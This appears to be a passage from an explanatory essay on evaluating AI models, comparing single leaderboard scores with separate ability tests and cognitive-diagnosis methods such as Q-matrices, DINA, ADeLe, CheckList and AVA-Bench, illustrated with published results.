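On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six different tasks, the worst mixture reversed the order of 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are more alike, it reversed 12%. Even when every task on the Open LLM Leaderboard kept at least half of its original answers, 13% of pairs were reversed and one model moved about 45 positions. These are worst cases, and an ordinary change of weights would usually have less effect. Across the benchmarks, the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the easier it was to change the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. Some correlation is unavoidable, because no choice of weights can reverse two models that every task puts in the same order.

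The choice of tasks has a similar effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that it can favour some types of model over others, and that under averaging, poor results on one task may keep a model from ranking well. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites work by Rofin and colleagues in which several traditional voting rules gave more robust rankings than a simple average, though Arrow's theorem still applies to any of these rules that use rankings alone.

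Supporters of a single ranking reply that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. Developers train language models on different and often secret data, so one model may have been trained for a test that another has not. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked roughly three quarters of the pairs of models in the same order before the training and nearly nine in ten after it.

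*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no training examples.

These results are good evidence that part of the disagreement doesn't come from differences in ability. They don't make ordinary leaderboards stable, because those test models without first preparing them equally. All 61 models in the experiment also had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. A company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes should care about the ranking after equal preparation, but for one that will use the model unchanged, the preparation the model already has is part of what it is buying.

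### More questions behind each score

A score based on few questions depends heavily on luck. Solving one more physics problem raises a model's CritPt score by 2.5 points but its Intelligence Index by only 0.25. Combining benchmarks can also average out the peculiarities of each one. Ho and colleagues compared their capability number with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

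Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove errors that the questions share. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that answers to some questions were more strongly correlated than the models' abilities could explain. Such questions partly repeat each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent ones. The submitter's identity also accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to a model's rank, more than the model's architecture did. Some of that 9% may reflect real differences in training, but a larger test wouldn't remove any part that is error.

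The argument from noise is also weak when a program writes the questions. Kuhnle could generate 10,000 test examples for each ability as easily as for all of them together. The argument is stronger for tests like CritPt, where each problem takes an expert time to write.

### Choosing one model

Zhu (2026) observes in *One Capability or Many* that leaderboard rankings influence what organisations buy and what regulators examine. A single score makes such decisions easier because people can weigh it against other factors, such as price. In July 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on its index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. With nine separate scores, a buyer would first have to work out whether the cheaper model was almost as good overall.

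Critics answer that buyers should look at the tests closest to their own needs. Zhang and colleagues object that developers need some measure of general quality, because training a different model for every use costs too much. They add that benchmarks for the same kind of task can disagree. The two mathematics benchmarks in their study had a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.55 before the extra training, so a buyer who wants a model for mathematics still has to decide which to trust.

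Having to choose one model isn't a reason to publish only one score, because a buyer with the separate results can also calculate a total with weights that suit the job. Artificial Analysis publishes both the separate results and a total. The total is useful to people who have no time to choose weights or aren't sure what they will need, but a one-point lead is a weak reason to buy a model when changing the weights can move a score by two points.

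### A list of abilities is a theory

Someone who writes a counting test assumes that counting is one ability. But a model might recognise small groups at a glance and estimate large ones, and the test would then average two abilities under one name. A set of such tests might also leave out an ability that nobody has thought of. A sample of real tasks avoids both risks. If a model can turn a folder of spreadsheets and emails into a report that the client accepts, the client doesn't need to know which abilities it used.

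But a sample has to be drawn from something, and there is no list of everything people might ask a model to do. *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, summarises an objection by Raji, Bender and colleagues, who compare general benchmarks to a children's-book museum that claims to display everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow arbitrary categories, and it includes everything else only through a door to the outside. The Intelligence Index has similar limits. It mostly tests English text, with separate tests for speech and other languages, and the 91 office tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four invented projects.

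Hardy and colleagues point out that a leaderboard ranking also implies that the combined score reflects one or more underlying capabilities, a theoretical assumption that people seldom check. Readers don't need this assumption to treat the score only as a success rate on a particular set of tasks, but they do need it to call the score "intelligence".

The argument therefore works best for a narrow job with good records. A firm can draw 500 of last year's invoices at random and count how many a model processes correctly, without any theory of the abilities involved. The designers of a general index have no such records, so they must choose its tasks themselves, much as the designer of a suite chooses which abilities to test.

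## The case for inferring an ability profile from mixed questions

Inferring an ability profile from mixed questions is a compromise between separate tests and a single benchmark. The method, called cognitive diagnosis, comes from educational testing, where researchers developed it to find out which parts of a subject a student has yet to learn. Someone first lists the sub-skills each question requires, and a program then finds the ability profile that best explains the answers.

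This approach has two attractions. The questions can stay realistic, and the tester can reuse an existing benchmark that many models have already taken.

Cognitive diagnosis also handles composite questions better than subscores do. Suppose half of a benchmark's counting questions also require judging positions. A model that counts well but confuses left with right might get 90% of the plain counting questions and 20% of the composite ones. Its counting subscore would be 55%, which would make it look poor at counting. Cognitive diagnosis takes into account which questions involve positions, so it can attribute the errors to judging positions instead of counting.

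### The Q-matrix

A Q-matrix is a table that shows which sub-skills each question needs. It has a row for each question and a column for each sub-skill, with a 1 where the question needs the sub-skill and a 0 where it doesn't.

Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, give an example from school arithmetic:

$$4\tfrac{4}{12} - 2\tfrac{7}{12} = 3\tfrac{16}{12} - 2\tfrac{7}{12} = 1\tfrac{9}{12} = 1\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

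The student borrows from the whole number, separates whole numbers from fractions, subtracts, and simplifies the result. This problem therefore has a 1 in all four columns. Changing it to $4\frac{9}{12} - 2\frac{3}{12}$ removes the need to borrow, so the entry for borrowing becomes 0.

A small Q-matrix for questions about images might look like this:

| Question | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
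| 1. How many cubes are there? | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Which shape is behind the red sphere? | 0 | 1 |
| 3. How many cubes are to the left of the red sphere? | 1 | 1 |
| 4. How many spheres are behind the blue cube? | 1 | 1 |

These questions also require recognising shapes and colours, but the table leaves that out on the assumption that every model can do it.

### The DINA model

The next step needs a rule that connects abilities to answers. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a question requires all of its sub-skills together, and the "noisy" allows for slips and lucky guesses:

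$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if the model has every sub-skill the question needs} \\ g & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Each question can have its own $s$ and $g$. Under this rule, a model with three of the four required sub-skills does no better than a model with none.

Suppose that $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$ for all four image questions, and that a model gets questions 1 and 4 right and questions 2 and 3 wrong. With two sub-skills there are four possible profiles. For each one, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the four observed results:

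| Abilities | 1 right | 2 wrong | 3 wrong | 4 right | Product | Probability of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0256 | 17% |
| Counting only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1152 | 76% |
| Spatial relations only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0032 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 5% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all four, which assumes that the profiles were equally likely beforehand. The best explanation is that the model can count, can't judge positions, and guessed question 4. A model that got questions 2 and 4 right instead would have the same total of 50%, but its most likely profile would be spatial relations only.

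Four questions leave considerable doubt, and more questions reduce it. Each right answer to a question like the first multiplies the odds that the model can count by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 8. Yes/no questions provide less evidence. If $g$ is 0.5, a right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

In practice nobody knows $s$ and $g$ in advance, so researchers estimate them from the answers of many students or models at once.

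### When one ability hides another

Suppose that some models can't recognise colours, and that every counting question in a benchmark mentions one, as in "How many red objects are there?" The benchmark also has questions that need only colour recognition. With the same values of $s$ and $g$, the chances of a right answer are:

| Abilities | Each counting question | Each colour question |
|---|---|---|
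| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Counting only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Colour recognition only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first two rows are identical, so if a model can't recognise colours, its answers contain no evidence about whether it can count, however many more questions of the same kinds it is asked.

The same reasoning applies to any list of sub-skills. A model with no sub-skills and a model that can only count will both fail any question that needs something besides counting, apart from lucky guesses. Only a question that needs counting alone can distinguish them. DINA can therefore distinguish every possible profile only if each sub-skill has at least one question that needs it and nothing else on the list. Chiu, Douglas and Li published this result in 2009.

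The requirements are stricter when researchers also have to estimate the slip and guess rates and how common each profile is. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Gu and Xu that adds two conditions. The first is that at least three questions must test each sub-skill. The second is that, after one single-skill question for each sub-skill is set aside, no two sub-skills may be tested by exactly the same set of remaining questions.

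This is a large concession to Kuhnle, because a unit test of counting consists of questions that need only counting. A tester who wants to infer profiles from mixed questions has to include some of these. But they don't have to form a separate suite, and they can use photographs instead of plain shapes. Once the test includes them, the composite questions provide further evidence about the same abilities.

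The problem also disappears if every model being compared can recognise colours. The tester can then drop the colour column, and "How many red objects are there?" tests only counting. Kuhnle's own tests, in which models count yellow circles, rely on a similar assumption.

The result also depends on DINA's strict "and". If models that can count but can't see colours did slightly better on these questions than models that can do neither, their answers would contain some evidence about counting. Some other diagnosis models allow for this, but the tester then has to estimate the effect of each ability separately.

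### Diagnosing language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to Open LLM Leaderboard results on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. After removing models and problems with less than 5% correct answers, they had 2,765 models and 903 problems.

Liu and colleagues generated the Q-matrix automatically. They used a language model to convert the text of each problem and its solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then sorted the problems into 28 groups by their embeddings and treated each group as one sub-skill. This gave them a draft Q-matrix, which their program could change where the models' answers pointed to different sub-skills.

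For example, one problem asks for the shortest distance between the origin and a curve. The draft listed only "range of functions" for it, and the program added "solve equations", which the solution involves.

With 28 sub-skills there are $2^{28}$ possible profiles, or about 268 million, which is too many for the program to compare them all, as was done in the example with four questions. Instead, it revises one entry at a time, such as whether a particular model has one of the sub-skills, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

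The results differ between abilities. DeepSeek models had an average mastery probability of 58% for common divisors and multiples, and only 20% for vector operations. But when Liu and colleagues averaged each model's mastery over all 28 sub-skills, the models ranked almost the same as they did by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. They take this as support for the estimates. It also means the diagnosis is useful mainly for showing differences between sub-skills, since accuracy already gives the ranking.

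How far those differences can be trusted depends on the program's accuracy, which Liu and colleagues tested on simulated data, where they knew the true profiles. With 30 sub-skills, 1,000 questions, and slip and guess rates of 30%, the program got 98% of the individual entries right. It got the whole profile right for only 61% of the simulated models, because one wrong entry out of 30 makes the whole profile wrong. With 2,000 questions, it got 94% of the profiles right.

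The real data were less favourable than the simulation. The average guess rate was 15%, but the average slip rate, which is how often a model fails a problem despite being judged to have every sub-skill it needs, was about one half. Liu and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The problems may also need abilities that the 28 labels leave out, in which case "mastery" is too strong a word.

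Half of the simulated questions needed only one sub-skill, and the mathematical guarantee that Liu and colleagues cite requires such questions for every sub-skill. The draft Q-matrix for MATH formally met this requirement because the sorting put each problem into exactly one group, but a hard competition problem may need more than one skill.

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, instead had experts write three new questions for each of 70 concepts from China's examination for certified public accountants, such as leases and fixed assets. They gave the 210 questions to 30 language models. In place of DINA, they used a method that looks for hidden skills from which it can reconstruct both the models' answers and the Q-matrix.

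Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of ByteDance's Doubao both answered 84% of the questions correctly. According to the diagnosis, Gemini was stronger on leases and contingencies, while Doubao was stronger on long-term investment and financing decisions, a difference an accounting firm would want to know about when choosing between them.

The number of concepts mastered is harder to interpret. Kuang and colleagues counted a concept as mastered if the estimated probability of mastery was above 90%. GLM4 came first with 40 of the 70 concepts, although its accuracy was only 63%, while this version of Doubao had 34. Perhaps Doubao made a few mistakes on many concepts and so fell just short of the threshold, whereas GLM4's mistakes were concentrated in fewer of them.

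Kuang and colleagues checked the diagnosis on two concepts that Claude 3.5 supposedly lacked. It had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. Five experts labeled the questions without knowing the original labels. Four matched the original labels on all six questions, and the fifth differed on two. This is good evidence for the labels but weak evidence for the statistics, because counting right answers for each concept would have revealed the same gap. With three questions per concept, the dataset is already close to a suite of 70 very small unit tests.

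The labels also helped show what a benchmark covers, without any diagnosis of a model's abilities. Kuang and colleagues applied them to 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an existing benchmark, and found that the questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, while commercial law came up 13 times.

### Who fills in the Q-matrix?

Labelling a large benchmark by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models to write Q-matrices. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 11 fraction problems and four sub-skills (borrowing, separating, subtracting and simplifying), which gave a Q-matrix with 44 entries.

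The researchers used four language models and two methods to build Q-matrices. In the direct method, the model filled in the whole table at once. In the step-by-step method, the model solved each problem and labelled every step with a sub-skill, and the researchers built the table from the labels. They ran each of 20 set-ups 100 times, which produced 2,000 Q-matrices.

The combined table for each set-up contained the entries that appeared in at least half of its 100 tables. The combined tables agreed with an experts' Q-matrix on 88% of entries for the direct method and 81% for the step-by-step method. But the individual tables varied a lot. On average, 25% of the entries changed at least once over the 100 repetitions with the direct method, and 41% with the step-by-step method.

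A table that a model produced consistently wasn't necessarily right. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same table all 100 times in two of the set-ups, but four of its 44 entries differed from the experts'. The experts' table may also contain errors, since two statistical checks suggested removing three of its entries.

The differences affect the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had 536 students' answers to the same problems. One of the combined tables fitted these answers about as well as the experts' table, but gave 36% of the students a different ability profile. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kim, who found that regenerating a Q-matrix with the same model and settings changed many students' profiles. Taking a majority vote over several attempts didn't solve the problem.

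None of the 2,000 tables had a single-skill question for every sub-skill. Neither did the experts' table, in which every problem that needs borrowing, separating or simplifying also needs basic subtraction. The problems therefore can't show whether a student who can't subtract fractions has the other three sub-skills, just as the questions couldn't show whether the model that couldn't recognise colours could count. The test would need new problems that don't involve subtraction, such as "Simplify 9/12", because better labels for the existing problems wouldn't fix this.

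### Rating how much a question demands

A Q-matrix records whether a question needs an ability, but not how much of it. A question that requires counting three cubes and one that requires counting ninety both get a 1 for counting. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the ones and zeros with ratings from 0 to 5 or above. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

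The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "some B are C" might get a 4 for logical reasoning but a 0 for understanding other people's minds.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using written instructions with three examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings were close to those that five people had agreed on, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.94 depending on the scale.

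ADELE uses scales chosen in advance, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. The factor analyses that Kearns (2025) discusses in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* instead derive scales from correlations between scores. A fixed list makes the results easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the abilities on it are the natural ones.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail well above level 5. Its accuracy on the questions used for this estimate was 62%. If a tester repeated the hardest of them 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The mix of easy and hard questions therefore affects the ability much less than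 it affects a total score.

Zhou and colleagues found very few questions that make demands on only one scale, so they estimated each ability using questions whose other demands were no higher than the demand on that ability. But a model that fails a question rated 4 for both quantitative and logical reasoning may lack only one of these abilities, yet the failure counts against both.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The designers of one set of civil service exam questions describe it as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time had only a narrow range of difficulty, so they couldn't show how a model's performance changes as such questions get harder.

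The main evidence for ADeLe comes from its predictions. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. The ratings included a nineteenth one for how hard the answer is to guess. The predictions were scored by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and counting how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. On average, it did so for 84% of pairs on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 84% on familiar tasks and 79% on new ones. A total score can't distinguish between the questions in a pair, because it assigns the same chance of success to every question.

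These predictions are much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking profile because they could have failed, but they don't prove that the 18 abilities are separate. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, and some scales tend to rise and fall together. Much of the success could come from recognising which questions are hard in general.

The test also had few questions hard enough for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, answered 84% correctly and still solved many of the questions at level 5. Today's models are considerably stronger, so estimating their limits would require harder questions. Researchers can add such questions without starting again because the scales have no upper limit. A company could then use the predictions to judge whether a model can handle a new kind of task, even if nobody has settled how many separate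 abilities there are.

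## Do separate tests reveal differences that the total hides?

In the invented example, models A and B both scored 78%, although B was 25 points better at counting. Researchers have found real models with similar totals and very different results on separate tests. Kuhnle looked for such differences between models that answer questions about images, and others have done the same for text and for vision models. Scores from before 2025 don't reflect today's much stronger models, but they are still useful evidence about the method.

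### Four models on CLEVR

Kuhnle compared a simple baseline with four model designs that other researchers had published between 2016 and 2018. All five describe each region of the image by a list of numbers, turn the question into another list, and combine the two to choose an answer. They differ mainly in how they combine them:

- The baseline merges all the regions into one summary of the image before it brings in the question.
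- Stacked attention uses the question to decide which regions should count most.
- The multimodal core adds the question to every region and processes each region separately.
- The relation network adds the question to every pair of regions and processes each pair.
- FiLM uses the question to rescale the numbers that describe the image, and repeats this in four layers.

Kuhnle gave the other parts of the models nearly the same settings, so that differences in the results would come from this step.

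Earlier papers had reported nearly perfect scores on CLEVR for most of these designs. Kuhnle could reproduce this only for FiLM, which reached 96% with its original settings. With the shared settings, the four designs scored between 83% and 88% when they used an image component already trained on photographs, and between 68% and 84% when they learned from the raw images.

The ShapeWorld tests also used raw images, so the wider range is the fairer comparison. Kuhnle emphasises that the models had performed about equally well on CLEVR in the literature. But in his own experiments, under matching conditions, their total CLEVR scores already differed by up to 16 points.

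### Joined statements, numbers and comparisons

The table shows the average accuracy that Kuhnle measured on each ShapeWorld test, in per cent, with a typical caption.

| Test | Caption | Baseline | Stacked attention | Multimodal core | Relation network | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a red square." | 92–93 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Two joined statements | "There is a square or a circle is green." | 69 | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73–74 |
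| Numbers | "Exactly two shapes are red squares." | 72 | about 84 | 89–90 | 89–90 | 89–90 |
| Fractions | "Not half the squares are red." | 73 | 78 | 83–84 | 88 | 83–84 |
| Same or different | "A square is the same colour as a circle." | 69 | 72–76 | 72–76 | 91 | 72–76 |
| Size and shade | "A red shape is smaller than a green circle." | 75 | 86–89 | 93–94 | 93–94 | 86–89 |

All four designs handle simple statements of existence almost perfectly, and their scores drop by more than 20 points when a caption joins two such statements with "and", "or", "if" or "if and only if". The separate tests reveal this weakness, but all four designs share it. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of caption would give each design about 85% without showing where the errors were.

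The joining word accounts for part of the difficulty: accuracy was 79–81% with "and" but only 64–65% with "if and only if". How the captions described the objects mattered more. FiLM got 99% of the joined captions right when they mentioned only colours, but 58% when they mentioned only shapes. It recognised shapes well in single statements, so the difficulty came from handling two shapes at once. A model given only the captions scored above 62% on this test, so a score of 73–74% is less impressive than it looks.

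The models do differ on the other tests. The relation network leads by at least 15 points on captions about whether two objects have the same shape or colour, but the multimodal core does about as well on captions about size and shade. Breaking the results down further didn't always reveal more. When Kuhnle compared accuracy for each number, fraction and modifier, the models scored lowest on much the same ones.

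### Spatial relations

The models differed most on position. On explicit relations, such as "A square is to the left of a circle", FiLM scored 77% and the relation network 74%. Stacked attention and the multimodal core scored at most five points above the baseline.

Two further tests use the relation to describe a single object. On captions like "The left square is red", FiLM and the relation network both reached 97%, while the multimodal core reached 78%. On captions like "The leftmost square is red", FiLM and the relation network again reached 97%, the multimodal core reached 85%, and stacked attention barely beat the baseline.

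The CLEVR totals do not predict this order. Stacked attention scored 74% on CLEVR from raw images and FiLM scored 84%, so the lowest score, 68%, belonged to either the multimodal core or the relation network. Yet both did clearly better than stacked attention when the relation was part of a description. The relation network also averaged about three points higher than FiLM across the nine ShapeWorld tests, although FiLM did better on CLEVR and on explicit spatial relations.

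A model may score low on the explicit test for reasons other than confusing left and right. *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2019) reports that FiLM got 95% on captions like "A red shape is above a blue shape" but about 66% on captions like "A square is above a circle". Both use the same relation, so most of the errors probably came from difficulty with two shapes.

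### Held-out combinations

On captions that named a held-out combination, such as "red square", all the models scored between 28% and 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence that they can't separate shape from colour, because they may have learned to reject words that appeared only in false captions during training.

Captions that name only a shape are better evidence, because they don't contain the suspicious words. Kuhnle found that FiLM's accuracy on these captions fell from 100% on familiar combinations to 86% on test data that included new ones when the pictures had a single object, and from 95% to 68% when they had more. FiLM still did well on captions that named only a colour. It had apparently learned to recognise shapes partly by the colours it had seen them in.

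An ordinary test set, with the same combinations as the training data, would not have revealed this. In a follow-up, Kuhnle increased the number of held-out combinations from six to thirteen. FiLM's accuracy on familiar combinations stayed at 99%, while its accuracy on the test with new ones fell from 85% to 79%.

In an earlier experiment with FiLM's original settings and an older version of ShapeWorld, however, the model handled simple new combinations perfectly, so the failure isn't inherent in its design.

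### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of separate tests to language. Their method, CheckList, uses a table whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The tester tries to fill each cell with tests.

A minimum functionality test is the closest to a unit test. It uses many simple sentences with known answers, which a program generates by swapping verbs and nouns in a template such as "I didn't love the food". An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the name of a city. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make a system rate the tweet as more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't require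 anyone to label the original sentences, because the tester only compares the system's answers before and after the change.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList on sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, together with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows each system's failure rate in per cent.

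| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

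BERT and RoBERTa had similar total scores, 92.7% and 94.8%, on the film-review benchmark used to train them. But when a sentence had a negation at the end, BERT failed 85% of the time and RoBERTa 7%.

Sorting the benchmark's own questions by ability would not have revealed this. About 18% of its sentences contain a negation, and on those BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%. A model can probably often judge a film review's sentiment from other clues, without understanding the negation. These scores are good evidence for Kuhnle's view that a subscore can't replace a test written for one ability. They also suggest that some failures on template sentences rarely matter in ordinary reviews.

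When trained to decide whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, the same two models had even closer overall scores, 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on pairs such as "What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent?" and the same question with "after" instead of "before". BERT wrongly treated these as duplicates every time, and RoBERTa never did. But on pairs asking whether someone is an adviser and whether they used to be one, RoBERTa failed 97% of the time and BERT 62%.

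To see whether CheckList helps people find errors, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Six worked without help, six received a list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tools.

| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
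| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came when participants had the list of abilities, which suggests that people mainly needed ideas for what to test. Participants rated the seriousness of the bugs they found themselves, but another person who had written no tests gave almost the same ratings overall.

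A separate session with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service is more convincing, because the team already tested its product thoroughly and had its own benchmark for negation. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### AVA-Bench

*AVA-Bench* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested vision foundation models, large networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. Researchers often evaluate these models by attaching a language model and asking mixed questions about images. One example is how many yellow dogs are to the left of a stop sign and facing backward, which requires counting, recognising colour, and judging orientation and position.

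AVA-Bench has separate tests for 14 visual abilities, with 218,000 image-question pairs from 26 existing datasets. Most of the images are photographs, unlike the plain shapes in ShapeWorld. To keep the questions simple, Mai and colleagues often draw a bounding box, a rectangle around the object the question is about. If a model has to estimate how far away a car is, the box marks the car so the model doesn't have to find it first.

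They attached nine vision models in turn to the same small language model. For each ability, they trained the connection between the two and adapted the language model, but left the vision model unchanged. The training and test questions covered the same kinds of object and the same range of answers. Six of the nine models came first on at least one ability:

| Vision model | What it learned from | Best of the nine at |
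|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-2 | Images with text | Reading text, counting, locating objects, recognising objects |
| AIMv2 | Images with text | Telling similar species or aircraft apart, emotions, textures |
| RADIO | The outputs of several other vision models | Estimating distance, comparing distances, spatial relations |
| SigLIP-1 | Images with text | Scenes, actions |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | Orientation |
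| SAM | Outlines of objects | Colour |

SAM estimated colour most accurately, with an average error of 9.9 on a standard scale of colour difference, compared with 12.3 for the next best model. Its average rank was second to last, so it would look like a poor choice from that figure alone.

CLIP and DINOv2 are a real counterpart to models A and B. Their ranks over the 14 abilities both average 5.1 when calculated from the individual ranks, though Mai and colleagues list the averages as 4.9 and 5.3. CLIP scored 60% at reading text, while DINOv2 scored 10%. DINOv2 was better at locating objects and at orientation, where it scored 86% to CLIP's 78%. The difference in reading text would matter a great deal to someone building a system to read street signs.

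The bounding boxes also helped explain failures on harder questions. With boxes around both objects, seven of the nine models scored above 99% on spatial relations. Mai and colleagues say all the models performed perfectly here, but in their detailed results SAM scored 90% and MiDaS, a model that learned to estimate depth, scored 54%. Without the boxes, the models differed much more, and those poor at locating objects did worst.

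Even a test of one ability can hide a difference. SAM and MiDaS came last overall at locating objects, mostly because they scored poorly on small ones. When the object filled 30–50% of the picture, they were almost as good as the other models.

### More recent models

Large multimodal models, which process images and text, also differ in ways that a total doesn't show. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students for questions that people find easy but that the leading chatbots of October 2025 got wrong. The researchers kept 235 questions, sorted them into 12 sub-tasks and tested 38 models.

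Models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index often scored differently on these questions. Closed models beat open ones with comparable index scores by about ten percentage points. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised some models for the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks.

Two sizes of the same model, Qwen3.5, both scored 63.9% on the text questions and had almost identical totals on questions with images, but the larger one did 10–14 points worse on several kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic. This is weak evidence of a hidden difference, because the 235 questions were divided among 12 sub-tasks, which left few for each. Counting objects in images had 21 questions, so one question was worth almost five points, and recognising attributes and patterns had only six.

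### Could the differences be due to chance?

Any two models will differ on some tests by luck, and the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one grows with the number of tests. These chance differences can come from which questions are in a test or from randomness in a model's training run.

The larger a test is, the less a score depends on which questions happen to be in it. Each of Kuhnle's tests has 10,000 questions, so the choice of questions rarely changes a score by more than a point. It can't explain the 19-point gap between FiLM and the multimodal core on captions like "The left square is red".

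Some of the rankings in AVA-Bench are very weak evidence of differences in ability, because the scores are so close that chance could explain the order. Mai and colleagues give one score per model for each ability, without error bars. On spatial relations, three models are ranked second, third and fourth with the same score of 99.50%. The seventh-place model scored 99.07%, which is about ten fewer correct answers than the leader out of roughly 1,600 questions. On textures, AIMv2 leads SigLIP-2 by about one question.

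The contrast between CLIP and DINOv2 is much more reliable. Mai and colleagues tested both models on two of the abilities, using several training settings. CLIP scored between 54% and 62% at reading text, while DINOv2 never scored above 11%. DINOv2 stayed slightly ahead at recognising objects in every setting where training was stable. Mai and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a much larger language model and got similar rankings of the vision models.

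More examples help less when they come from one template. A model that misreads "before becoming an agent" will probably misread "before becoming an editor" too, so hundreds of such pairs are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds. RoBERTa never failed on those pairs, but it failed 34% of the time when Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm. Showing that a model understands "before" and "after" therefore requires several templates.

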